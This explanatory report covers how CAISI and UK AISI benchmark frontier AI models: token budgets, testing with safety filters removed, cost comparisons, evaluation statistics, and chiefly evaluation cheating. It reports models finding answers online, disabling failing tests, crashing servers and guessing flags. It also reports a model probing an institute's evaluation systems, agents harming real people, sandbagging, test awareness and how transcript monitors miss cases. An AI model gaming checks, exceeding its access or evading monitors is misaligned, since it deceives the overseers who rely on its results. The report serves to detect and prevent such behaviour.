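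*Unsolved problems* have no published answers that a model could have memorized, and they can be as hard as the evaluator likes. But nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is until somebody solves it. If every model fails, the evaluator learns very little about which model is better. Once a solution is public, the problem is no longer useful for testing later models.

Checking solutions can also take a lot of work. Nine outside mathematicians verified OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 problem about points in a plane, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). But Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that another AI-found result was extremely quick to verify. A government suite would need formal proofs or problems whose solutions are quick to check.

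A more practical option is to ask mathematicians for results they have proved but not yet published. The evaluator would know that every problem has a solution and roughly how hard each one is, and the models couldn't have seen the answers. With 100 such problems written in Lean, the score would be the percentage solved. The problems would lose their value as the papers came out, so CAISI would have to pay for a steady supply.

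*HLE-Diamond*, a refined, 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, would be easier to adopt. CAISI has retired the original, which Epoch AI describes as 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, from nearly 1,000 experts. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026) say in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they made the original because models were scoring above 90% on older tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026.

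That leaves more room for scores to rise than the contests do, though perhaps not for long. The best score on the original exam was 8% in early 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools in November 2026. HLE-Diamond could help CAISI rank strong models for a while, but it tests hard questions that experts have already solved, which is different from doing research.

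For science, CAISI already has a candidate in the other half of FrontierScience, the PhD-level research problems. Its May report mentions these problems, but its July report shows that CAISI ran only the Olympiad track. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have the same scores in both reports, so the May results almost certainly leave out the research problems too.

The Research track has 60 public problems. Scientists based them on their own work and designed each to take at least three to five hours. For each problem, an expert listed what a good answer should contain, with the items worth ten points in total. A judge model awards the points, and a score of seven or more counts as a success. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 25% of the Research problems, compared with 77% on the Olympiad track.

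These scores depend much more on the judge. An answer that earns seven points passes and one that earns six and a half fails, so a small disagreement about one item can change the result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this grading is less objective than checking a single number. They also didn't measure how well human scientists do on the problems, which test how well a model carries out a research task chosen by someone else. CAISI could still run the track alongside its current science benchmarks and have experts regrade answers that score close to seven.

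## How are models tested under equal conditions?

A benchmark score depends on the scaffold, budget and settings as well as the model. A few wrong settings ruined GLM-5.3's first ExploitBench result in Japan. The rules for submitting answers also affect the score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), six models could keep submitting answers on SWE-Bench Pro after their first one, and got credit if any answer was right. This raised the average score by 14.4 percentage points, while nearly doubling the usual token budget added only 0.3.

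CAISI gives every model the same scaffold and budget on a given agent benchmark. For most of these benchmarks, it uses the *ReAct* agent from Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation software. ReAct is a simple scaffold in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. The budget is 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified and 1 million on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. For ExploitBench, CAISI adjusts the scaffold to match the benchmark's public version and allows 300 messages per task.

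### How weighted tokens work

A *token* is a piece of text, such as a short word or part of a longer one. A language model keeps no memory between turns, so the scaffold sends it the whole record of the job each time. By turn 50, the model has read its original instructions 50 times. Developers charge much less for text that their computers have recently processed and stored (*cached* text), and CAISI's formula also gives rereading a low weight:

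weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Unique input counts each piece of text once, while total input counts it every time the model reads it. A new input token adds 0.25 to the count the first time the model reads it and 0.02 each time after that.

Suppose an agent starts with 3,000 tokens of instructions. On each turn the model writes 1,000 tokens and the computer returns 2,000, and all of this joins the record. The model then reads 3,000 tokens on the first turn, 6,000 on the second and 300,000 on the hundredth. After 100 turns the count is:

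| | Tokens | Weight | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100,000 | 100% | 100,000 |
| Unique input | 300,000 | 23% | 69,000 |
| Total input | 15,150,000 | 2% | 303,000 |
| Sum | | | 472,000 |

The agent has almost used up the SWE-Bench Verified budget, mostly by rereading. Each turn also costs more than the one before, so doubling the budget doesn't double the number of turns. This agent gets 103 turns from 500,000 weighted tokens and 156 from 1 million. (By then it is reading 468,000 tokens at a time, which is more than some models can take in. A scaffold can replace older turns with a summary, which also makes the budget last longer.)

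Evaluators have to choose the weights, because relative prices differ between models. OpenAI charges 17% as much for new input to GPT-5.4 mini as for output, and less than 2% as much for cached input. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures are 50% and 0.4%, so no single set of weights fits both price lists. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts new input at half the weight of output and cached input at a twentieth. Compared with CAISI's weights, these make an agent that takes many short steps use up its budget sooner relative to one that thinks at length before each step.

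### Whom does an equal budget favour?

An equal token budget favours models that write little. If the agent in the example wrote 5,000 tokens per turn instead of 1,000, it would get about 81 turns from 1 million weighted tokens, not 156. This may be fair, since models that write more also cost their users more. But CAISI runs GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at maximum thinking, as their developers recommend, and a model that thinks longer on each turn may run out of budget on a task it could have finished.

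Models given the same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts to run. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, UK AISI estimated the cost of running a model on a cyber range with 100 million tokens at developers' advertised prices. The cost was roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so someone with $85 could make one attempt with Opus 4.6 or about 70 with V4 Pro. Giving both models the same number of tokens is a reasonable way to compare their skill, but the results are little help in estimating what an attacker with a fixed amount of money could do.

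The size of the token budget also affects results. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests the institute ran with Irregular, a security company. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain required twice as many extra tokens as the last. The runs were still fairly cheap, at about $10 on average.

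McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, then tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models in other fields. They used one ReAct scaffold and compared the scores at typical published budgets with those at much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Field | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
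| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks. Testers already allow a lot of tokens in software engineering, so the small gains in the two software rows don't mean that budgets are unimportant there. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget hundreds of times larger hardly helped. Extra tokens probably help most when a model can check its work, for example by running its code, and use what it learns. But they don't help on every agent task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark of defensive security work.

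These budgets are not directly comparable with CAISI's, because UK AISI counts every token in full, including reread ones. Counted this way, the example agent would use about 16 million tokens under CAISI's SWE-Bench Verified budget and about 37 million under the PortBench budget. CAISI's limits are therefore less strict than they look. However, 1 million weighted tokens can never amount to more than 50 million ordinary ones, because even reread tokens count at 2%. UK AISI has found cyber tasks on which models need more than that.

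A tight budget can also understate the lead of the strongest models. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, another July 2026 analysis, measured the length of cyber tasks, in human working time, that models could complete with an 80% success rate. For frontier models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones, and the estimated trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the same is true on CAISI's benchmarks, its budgets probably understate the lead of the best American models.

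The token budget doesn't always change a comparison, though. UK AISI matched each open-weight model with a closed model of similar cyber ability, and the matches were the same at 2.5 million tokens as at 50 million. A modest budget may be enough to rank models even if it is too small to show the most they can do.

UK AISI prefers to publish a curve of scores against budget. If the curve is still rising at the end, readers know that the last score is a minimum. CAISI gives one score per benchmark, perhaps because curves need long runs. Some evaluations already take hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*. The paper introduces a tool that stops repeating tests once the estimate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, the tool saved 57–97% of planned runs, though it would save less for an evaluator who plans only a few repeats.

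### Equal treatment or best effort

*Elicitation*, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, can conflict with equal treatment. A developer may have trained its model to work with a particular scaffold, and a generic ReAct agent won't suit every model equally well. If testers improve the scaffold for one model, they have to decide whether to spend as much time on the others.

CAISI mostly treats models alike on agent tasks but makes exceptions elsewhere, such as using Z.ai's own prompt for GLM-5.2 on the mathematics contests. UK AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models in its July comparison and says it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about one workday on elicitation for each of the DeepSeek and Qwen models in one evaluation, and warned that other scaffolds might work much better. It also gave two DeepSeek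 models 8 million tokens per run and the other models 2 million. It expected only one of the models to benefit substantially from more tokens, so the unequal budgets probably didn't distort the comparison much.

A score from a quick, standard set-up is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't, because attackers can build better tools.

### Running a downloaded model

CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on cloud servers that it controls, rather than through the developers' services or other hosting companies. This way CAISI knows exactly which version it is testing, and nobody else can filter the requests or change the model partway through a test. But CAISI has to set up the models itself and can make mistakes that the developers wouldn't.

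One choice is how precisely to store the model's weights. The released FP16 version of GLM-5.2 uses 16 bits for each weight, while the FP8 version uses eight. Going from 16 bits to eight is a form of *quantisation*, which means rounding the weights to fewer possible values. This halves the memory they need, from 1,000 gigabytes to 500 for a model with 500 billion weights, but it can make the model slightly worse.

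CAISI used the FP8 version because Z.ai seems to serve it to its users. The test therefore reflects what Z.ai's customers probably get, but someone with enough hardware could run the FP16 version and perhaps get slightly better results.

CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, to rule out faults in its testing and to check that the rounding had done no significant damage. It did the same for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only on GPQA-Diamond. Cutting a model's reasoning short or formatting its prompts badly would probably have lowered these scores.

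The check has two weaknesses. GLM-5.2's GPQA-Diamond score has a standard error of two points, so a loss of one or two points could easily go unnoticed. More importantly, the model answers each question in one reply, so the check can't detect mistakes in passing earlier reasoning back to the model between turns, such as the one the Japanese institute made with GLM-5.3. CAISI could detect such mistakes by also reproducing a developer's score on an agent benchmark, using the developer's scaffold and budget. Doing this on SWE-Bench Verified would also test CAISI's explanation for why V4 Pro scored lower there than DeepSeek had reported.

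### Testing with the filters off

American developers protect their models with two kinds of safeguards. *Model-level safeguards* are trained into the model, so that it refuses certain requests. *System-level safeguards* operate outside the model. For example, a separate program may read requests and replies and block the ones that look like hacking.

For the capability comparison in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the three American models (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview) without their system-level safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI did the same with the American models in their joint assessment of Kimi K3. With safeguards on, a filter might stop a model early in an ExploitBench task, and the model would score almost nothing even if it could have built the whole exploit.

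The public versions have these filters on, so the cyber scores describe systems that ordinary customers can't use. A security company that buys access to Opus 4.8 to test a client's network may find that the filter blocks the kind of work the model was scored on. The scores are still useful to a government that wants to know what could happen if the filters failed or somebody stole the model, but they don't show how much help a criminal could get from the public version.

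Someone who runs GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers gets no system-level safeguards unless they add some, so CAISI tested roughly what any user can have. CAISI found that the best American models are better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.2 may still be more useful to a hacker whom those models' filters would stop.

CAISI left model-level safeguards on for all models, which may lower some scores. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks, mainly ones that involved taking software apart to see how it works. The testers got past these refusals by trying a few more times. Users of an open-weight model can also edit its weights to remove the refusals (*abliteration*). CAISI didn't try this, so its tests may understate what a determined attacker could do with an open-weight model.

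CAISI used the American models' public configurations for its separate tests of safeguards and agent hijacking. On ten ExploitBench tasks, it counted how many messages each model completed before the model refused or a filter intervened, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

### What does it cost to solve a task?

In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of an American model. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. That model scored 749 on CAISI's combined capability scale, close to V4 Pro's 800.

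V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks in the comparison. The results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI left out PortBench, because its cost method can't yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. It used the developers' prices, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
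| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |

These prices help explain why the result varied. If both models used the same number of tokens for the 100-turn job described earlier, V4 Pro would cost about $1.09 and GPT-5.4 mini $1.79, because rereading cached text is much cheaper with V4 Pro. But if each read 100,000 tokens of new text and wrote a 2,000-token summary, V4 Pro would cost about 18 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 8 cents. The models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so it's impossible to tell which is cheaper from the prices alone.

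CAISI's method of choosing the American model is flawed because it could exclude a model that is cheaper to use. A model that costs three times as much per token but needs only a quarter of the tokens would be cheaper overall, yet CAISI would have removed it before measuring what it cost to use. The result therefore supports the claim that V4 Pro is usually cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on these tasks more strongly than it supports CAISI's broader statement that V4 Pro is more cost-efficient than "other models of similar capability".

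CAISI counts only the tasks that both models solve. This prevents a model from looking cheap because it gives up quickly, and it means that both models are doing the same work. But it leaves out whatever they spend on failures, which can reverse the result. Suppose two models each try 100 tasks:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 80 | 60 |
| Cost of each solved task | $1.00 | $0.80 |
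| Cost of each failed task | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Total cost | $120 | $128 |
| Total cost per solved task | $1.50 | $2.13 |

Model B is 20% cheaper on the tasks that both models solve. But a customer who gives it all 100 tasks pays 42% more per solved task and still has 40 unsolved tasks.

The tasks that both models solved also tend to be the easier ones. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini each solved about 32% of CTF-Archive-Diamond, so the cost comparison leaves out at least two-thirds of that benchmark. The effect is small in mathematics, where each model solved at least 90% of the problems. UK AISI's July comparison is even more selective, counting only tasks that both models solved on every attempt. On those, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28. Counting failures would be unlikely to reverse such a wide gap, but it could change its size a lot.

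Irregular's proposed measure, *cost per success*, divides the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes, as in the last row of the table. A model can do well on this measure by solving only cheap, easy tasks, so CAISI could publish it with the cost of shared successes and the share of tasks each model solved.

Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. CAISI's September 2025 comparison had favoured an American model over DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek has cut V4 Pro's prices since the May report. At the prices in that report, even 100 million cached tokens would have cost $1.45, more than UK AISI's estimate of $1.19 for a whole 100-million-token run in July.

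## How do evaluators know that a task was really solved?

Two models with the same tools and budget may still not be tested on the same thing, because one may use its tools to look up the answers. CAISI found cases of this when it searched its own past test records, and published the results in December 2025. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the study, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and how they built it, even if the model breaks no explicit rule. According to CAISI's *Background* to the study, a shortcut spoils the measurement whether or not the model understood that the evaluators would object.

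Hamin and Edelman divide the cases into two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the model gets information that reveals the answer. This happens during the test, so it can affect tasks newer than the model's training data. In *grader gaming*, the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

### What CAISI found in its own records

Players have posted solutions to many of Cybench's 40 challenges online. CAISI identified three cases in which GPT-5 passed by finding a solution or flag online. It identified one such case for o3 and none for the other models it tested.

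On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI gave five models one attempt at each of 498 tasks, with internet access so that they could install software. On two tasks, o3 looked up a newer version of the program that already contained the fix. CAISI also found five tasks that o4-mini passed without really fixing the bug, for example by disabling the failing check. It found no successful cheating of either kind by GPT-5, Opus 4 or DeepSeek R1-0528.

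Hamin and Edelman give these figures as minimums:

| Benchmark | How models passed | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Looked up newer code | 0.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the target server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

The percentages cover all models' runs combined, so the effect on a single model can be larger. All the SWE-Bench Verified cases in the 0.2% row came from o4-mini, and they made up 1% of its runs. The CVE-Bench figure is a share of all attempts, so the share of passes that were false is higher. If models passed 30% of their attempts, for example, about one pass in six would be false.

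All the models that CAISI names as having cheated successfully are American. If CAISI had counted their cheated passes as real, it would have slightly overstated the American lead over China. But CAISI tested more American models than Chinese ones, so the pattern is only weak evidence that American models cheat more.

Most attempts at cheating failed. Every model guessed at flags on Cybench, for example, but none guessed correctly. UK AISI found attempts by all five newer models in its own cyber tests, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that its staff read transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and that it knows of no successful cheating in those results.

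It isn't clear whether stronger models cheat more. AISI saw no such trend, but CAISI cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who made impossible versions of common benchmarks, which models could pass only by cheating. They found that more capable models generally cheated more often.

### How a few false passes change a score

Suppose two models can each solve 20 of a benchmark's 40 tasks, so both should score 50%. One of them also finds the answers to three more tasks online. It scores 23 out of 40, or 57.5%, and appears to lead by 7.5 percentage points.

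Repeated runs can dilute the effect of looked-up answers on a score. If testers run each of the 40 tasks five times and the model looks up answers in three of the 200 runs, its score rises by 1.5 points. CAISI ran Cybench a different number of times for different models, so GPT-5's three cases may have added as much as 7.5 points or much less. GPT-5 might also have solved some of those tasks without looking up the answers.

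Testers then have to decide how to score the three false passes. Counting them as failures gives 20 out of 40, or 50%, which is too harsh if the model could have solved those tasks itself. Discarding them gives 20 out of 37, or 54%, which is too generous if the model mostly looks up answers to tasks it can't solve. Rerunning the three tasks without internet access would show which score is more accurate.

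How evaluators score cheating hardly matters when there are only a few cases, but it can decide the result when there are many. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

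### Reading the transcripts

To find false passes, evaluators read *transcripts*, the records of what the model wrote, which commands it ran and what came back. One transcript can exceed 10,000 words and a test can produce thousands of them, so evaluators use language models to do most of the reading. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the process:

1. Staff write a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count.
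2. A program combines this list with the transcript, the original score and the intended solution.
3. Three language models read the result. Each reports any cheating it detects, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages.
4. The program combines their scores. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, so ratings of 8, 6 and 2 would count but 7, 4 and 2 would not.
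5. People check the flagged runs. In this study, they confirmed every case that CAISI reported as successful cheating.

Reviewing models are much more accurate when they have the official solution. Without it, they often misclassified legitimate methods as shortcuts, because competition organisers hide flags in many different places.

CAISI has published no error rates for this system. UK AISI tested its own monitor on known examples of cheating to estimate how many it misses, but doesn't give the figure in its post. The best published result is for detecting refusals, which is easier because a refusal is usually more obvious than a copied answer. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide written with CAISI and METR staff, describes a test of a refusal detector on 400 samples. The detector scored 0.998 on a measure that combines misses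 and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, but one researcher supplied all the correct labels.

The human check removes false alarms but does little to find cheating that the reviewing models missed. Suppose 1,300 transcripts include four cases of cheating, and the models catch three of them and wrongly flag 1% of the honest runs. People then read about 16 transcripts and can discard the 13 false alarms, but nobody reads the fourth case. Dubois and colleagues recommend also reading a sample of the transcripts that the models didn't flag. Sampling works well for common problems, but a random sample of 100 would include the missed case only about 8% of the time.

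Testers also can't rely on asking the model what it did. In UK AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions. The problem may get worse, because newer models can do more without writing down their steps. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was for problems that would take about six minutes.

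Remembered answers are especially hard to detect because the model doesn't have to take any suspicious action. In one test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and had GLM-5.3 look for them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though in some runs it only supported what the model had already found. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this won't help it find a flaw that was already in the original.

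### Closing the loopholes

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends changes to the tasks as well as better detection. Most of them also make the test less like real work:

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Run coding tests offline | Copying published repairs | Programmers normally look things up |
| Limit cyber tests to approved websites | Finding published solutions | Attackers can use the whole internet |
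| Delete code histories and leftover files | Finding the answer in the test environment | Programmers use a project's history to understand its code |
| State the rules clearly in the prompt | Models reading the task differently | Rules that are too strict forbid normal methods |
| Add hidden tests and protect the scoring files | Code that only fits the visible tests | Small, though programmers can usually see their project's tests |
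| Fix bugs that allow shortcuts, and fail or discard runs that break the rules | Passing without the intended skill | A real attacker may be satisfied with a shortcut |

The last row matters most for cybersecurity. A criminal who wants to take a website offline succeeds by crashing the server, whichever flaw makes that possible. CAISI counts the crash as a false pass on CVE-Bench only because it wants to know whether the model can exploit a particular flaw.

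CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline. In cyber tests, it lets models install software and visit approved sites. This seems a reasonable compromise, because models had mostly used the internet to install software, though some had consulted documentation. CAISI reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when the testing company Scale AI blocked just one site, Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks.

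CAISI also found that its rules had been unclear. Its CVE-Bench prompt had told models not to look up more information about the flaw, although human researchers would normally download the program's source code to study it. The new prompt allows this but forbids looking up detailed analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it.

Giving agents internet access during a test can also be dangerous. UK AISI did this in a cyber test to match what an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

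### Failures that hide ability

A capable model can also fail a task it could have solved. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 attempts at hacking challenges by nine anonymised models. One model refused in at least 30% of its attempts, often by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers. The researchers couldn't tell whether it was able to solve the tasks it had refused. A model that could solve half the tasks but refused 30% of the time would score about 35%.

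Searching for words such as "sorry" misses some refusals, because models refuse in many ways. In AISI's study, several models didn't refuse outright, but after a while they stopped using their tools and said that the task was impossible or asked the user for help. Giving up like this is harder to classify as a false failure than a refusal is. A model that gives up too early would also be less useful in real work, but AISI thought that different prompts might keep some of these models working.

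The test environment can also be broken. A program may be missing, or a tool may cut off its output. One of UK AISI's cyber tasks was impossible because of a configuration error, and the model being tested tried to break into the institute's evaluation systems instead. Running a known solution first would catch most such errors, but not faults that affect only one model, such as the wrong settings behind GLM-5.3's first ExploitBench result in Japan.

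Searching for false failures can bias a comparison. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals because the scores on their test were unexpectedly low. If testers investigate only the results that surprise them, they will probably correct more errors for the models they expected to do well. They should check every model's passes and failures in the same way.

### When a model suspects a test

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This can be hard to distinguish from a genuine failure, but a model that solves hard tasks and fails much easier ones is worth investigating.

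To underperform only in tests, a model has to recognise them. 凤凰网科技 reported in December 2026 that in 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model may suspect a test without behaving differently because of it. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic's report on the model for giving little or no estimate of how much its behaviour changes.

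A model that suspects it is being tested may hold back, so a failure is weaker evidence about its ability. A genuine pass is still good evidence, because suspicion can't give a model the skill to break into a server. A capability score that excludes false passes is therefore best read as a minimum, and a gap between two models could be misleading if only one of them held back.

A model may behave well in a behaviour test because it suspects it is being tested. It might leave private files alone during the test but open them when it thinks nobody is watching. UK AISI's cheating rates may likewise understate how much models cheat in ordinary use, if the models suspected a test.

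## How certain is a benchmark score?

A model's benchmark score depends partly on chance. The model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, and it might have scored higher or lower if the evaluators had picked other problems. The *standard error* measures how far a score typically lies from the true value because of this chance variation. A *95% confidence interval* runs from about two (1.96) standard errors below the score to two above it. A score of 80% with a standard error of 3 points therefore has an interval of about 74% to 86%. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value.

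### Accuracy on these tasks, or on all such tasks

An evaluator might want either of two "true values". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) separates *benchmark accuracy*, how well a model does on the exact tasks in a benchmark, from *generalised accuracy*, how well it would do on all tasks of that kind.

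Suppose a model always solves the same 24 of a benchmark's 30 problems and always fails the other six. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and repeating the test won't change that. But another 30 problems of the same kind might include four that it can't solve, or nine. The 95% interval for its generalised accuracy, meaning its accuracy across all problems of that kind, is about 66% to 94%.

Scores vary because tasks differ in difficulty and because a model's attempts at the same task differ. The draft AI 800-2 names both sources of variation, according to Princeton University's comment to NIST. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because attempts differ. Generalised accuracy is uncertain for both reasons, so it has a wider interval. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that answers still vary when a model's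 temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) is set to zero, for example because of how a provider's computers group requests.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for generalised accuracy that combines the two sources. With *n* tasks and *K* attempts at each:

standard error = √[(variance between tasks + variance within a task / *K*) / *n*]

Adding tasks reduces the error from variance both between and within tasks, but adding attempts at each task reduces only the error from variance within tasks. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, which makes the variance between tasks 1/12 and the average variance within a task 1/6. With 30 tasks, the standard error is 9.1 points for one attempt at each, 6.5 for four attempts and 5.3 for an unlimited number, so the evaluator has to add tasks to get below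 5.3.

### An example with 30 problems

If a model tries each of OTIS-AIME 2025's 30 problems once and gets 97% right, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 30), or about 3.1 points. In CAISI's July report, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 97.1%, with a standard error of only 1.2 points.

CAISI must have given the models several attempts at each problem, because 29 correct answers out of 30 would be 96.7%. It doesn't say how many attempts, but seven would fit. That would make 210 answers in total, and 204 correct would be 97.1%, with a standard error of √(0.971 × 0.029 / 210), or 1.2 points.

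This calculation treats the attempts as if they were at 210 different problems. Miller warns against pooling attempts like this, because answers to the same question aren't independent. How much the pooling matters depends on where the six failures fell. The table shows two possibilities, with standard errors in percentage points:

| | Six problems failed once each | One problem failed six times |
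|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Generalised accuracy | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| All 210 attempts pooled | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the first case, the failures are mostly due to chance, and repeated attempts make the score more precise. In the second, the model almost never solves one of the problems. Seven attempts make that clear but don't show how common such problems are, so the error for generalised accuracy is almost as large as with one attempt per problem. In this second case, the pooled figure of 1.2 is too large for benchmark accuracy and less than half of what generalised accuracy requires.

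CAISI probably pooled the attempts. With four attempts per problem on the other two contests, the same formula reproduces nearly all of its other error estimates for mathematics. If CAISI had averaged each problem's attempts first, the formula would match this closely only if failures were spread almost evenly across problems, but they are usually concentrated in the hard ones.

Counting repeated attempts at a problem as independent can affect conclusions. On FrontierScience, CAISI's published errors are consistent with pooling two attempts at each of the 100 problems. Mythos Preview beat GLM-5.2 by 8.5 points, and those errors give a 95% interval for the lead of roughly 0.4 to 16.6 points. If each model's two answers almost always agreed, the second attempt added hardly any information, and the interval should be about −3 to 20 points, which includes zero.

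The formula also understates the uncertainty of a perfect score. CAISI reports 100.0% with an error of 0.0 for GPT-5.5 on OTIS-AIME 2025, but the model might still fail some similar problems. A model that failed one in ten would still get 30 different problems right about 4% of the time.

### The statistical model in NIST AI 800-3

Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider a *generalised linear mixed model* (GLMM), which is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. The simplest version for pass-or-fail results is:

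log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* − *d*

Here *p* is the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly, *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The left side is the *log-odds* of success, which is 0 when *p* is 50%, 2 when it is 88% and −2 when it is 12%. Log-odds can take any value, so the equation never gives a chance below 0% or above 100%. CAISI's combined capability score uses item response theory, which is closely related to this equation.

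The model is "mixed" because it has two kinds of terms. Ability is a *fixed effect*, a separate number for each AI model, because the evaluator wants to know about those particular models. Difficulty is a *random effect* because the questions stand for a larger population. The analysis treats their difficulties as draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates its width. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used the same approach to compare language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 scientific papers. It gave each language model and each question a fixed effect, and each paper a random effect because the papers stood for scientific papers in general.

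To get generalised accuracy, the evaluator averages the model's chance of success over the whole distribution of difficulties. Using only the average difficulty would give the wrong answer. For example, a model with an ability of 3 has a 95% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly. On three questions with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, which also average 0, its chances are 99%, 95% and 73%, and the average is 89%.

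NIST tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models. The models answered questions from GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (academic questions in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares three methods:

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
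| Simple average, with the standard deviation of the results divided by √*n* | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest of the three |
| Average of several attempts per question, without a statistical model | Valid and narrower | Valid and narrower |
| GLMM | Not shown in the comparison | Narrowest, if the assumptions hold |

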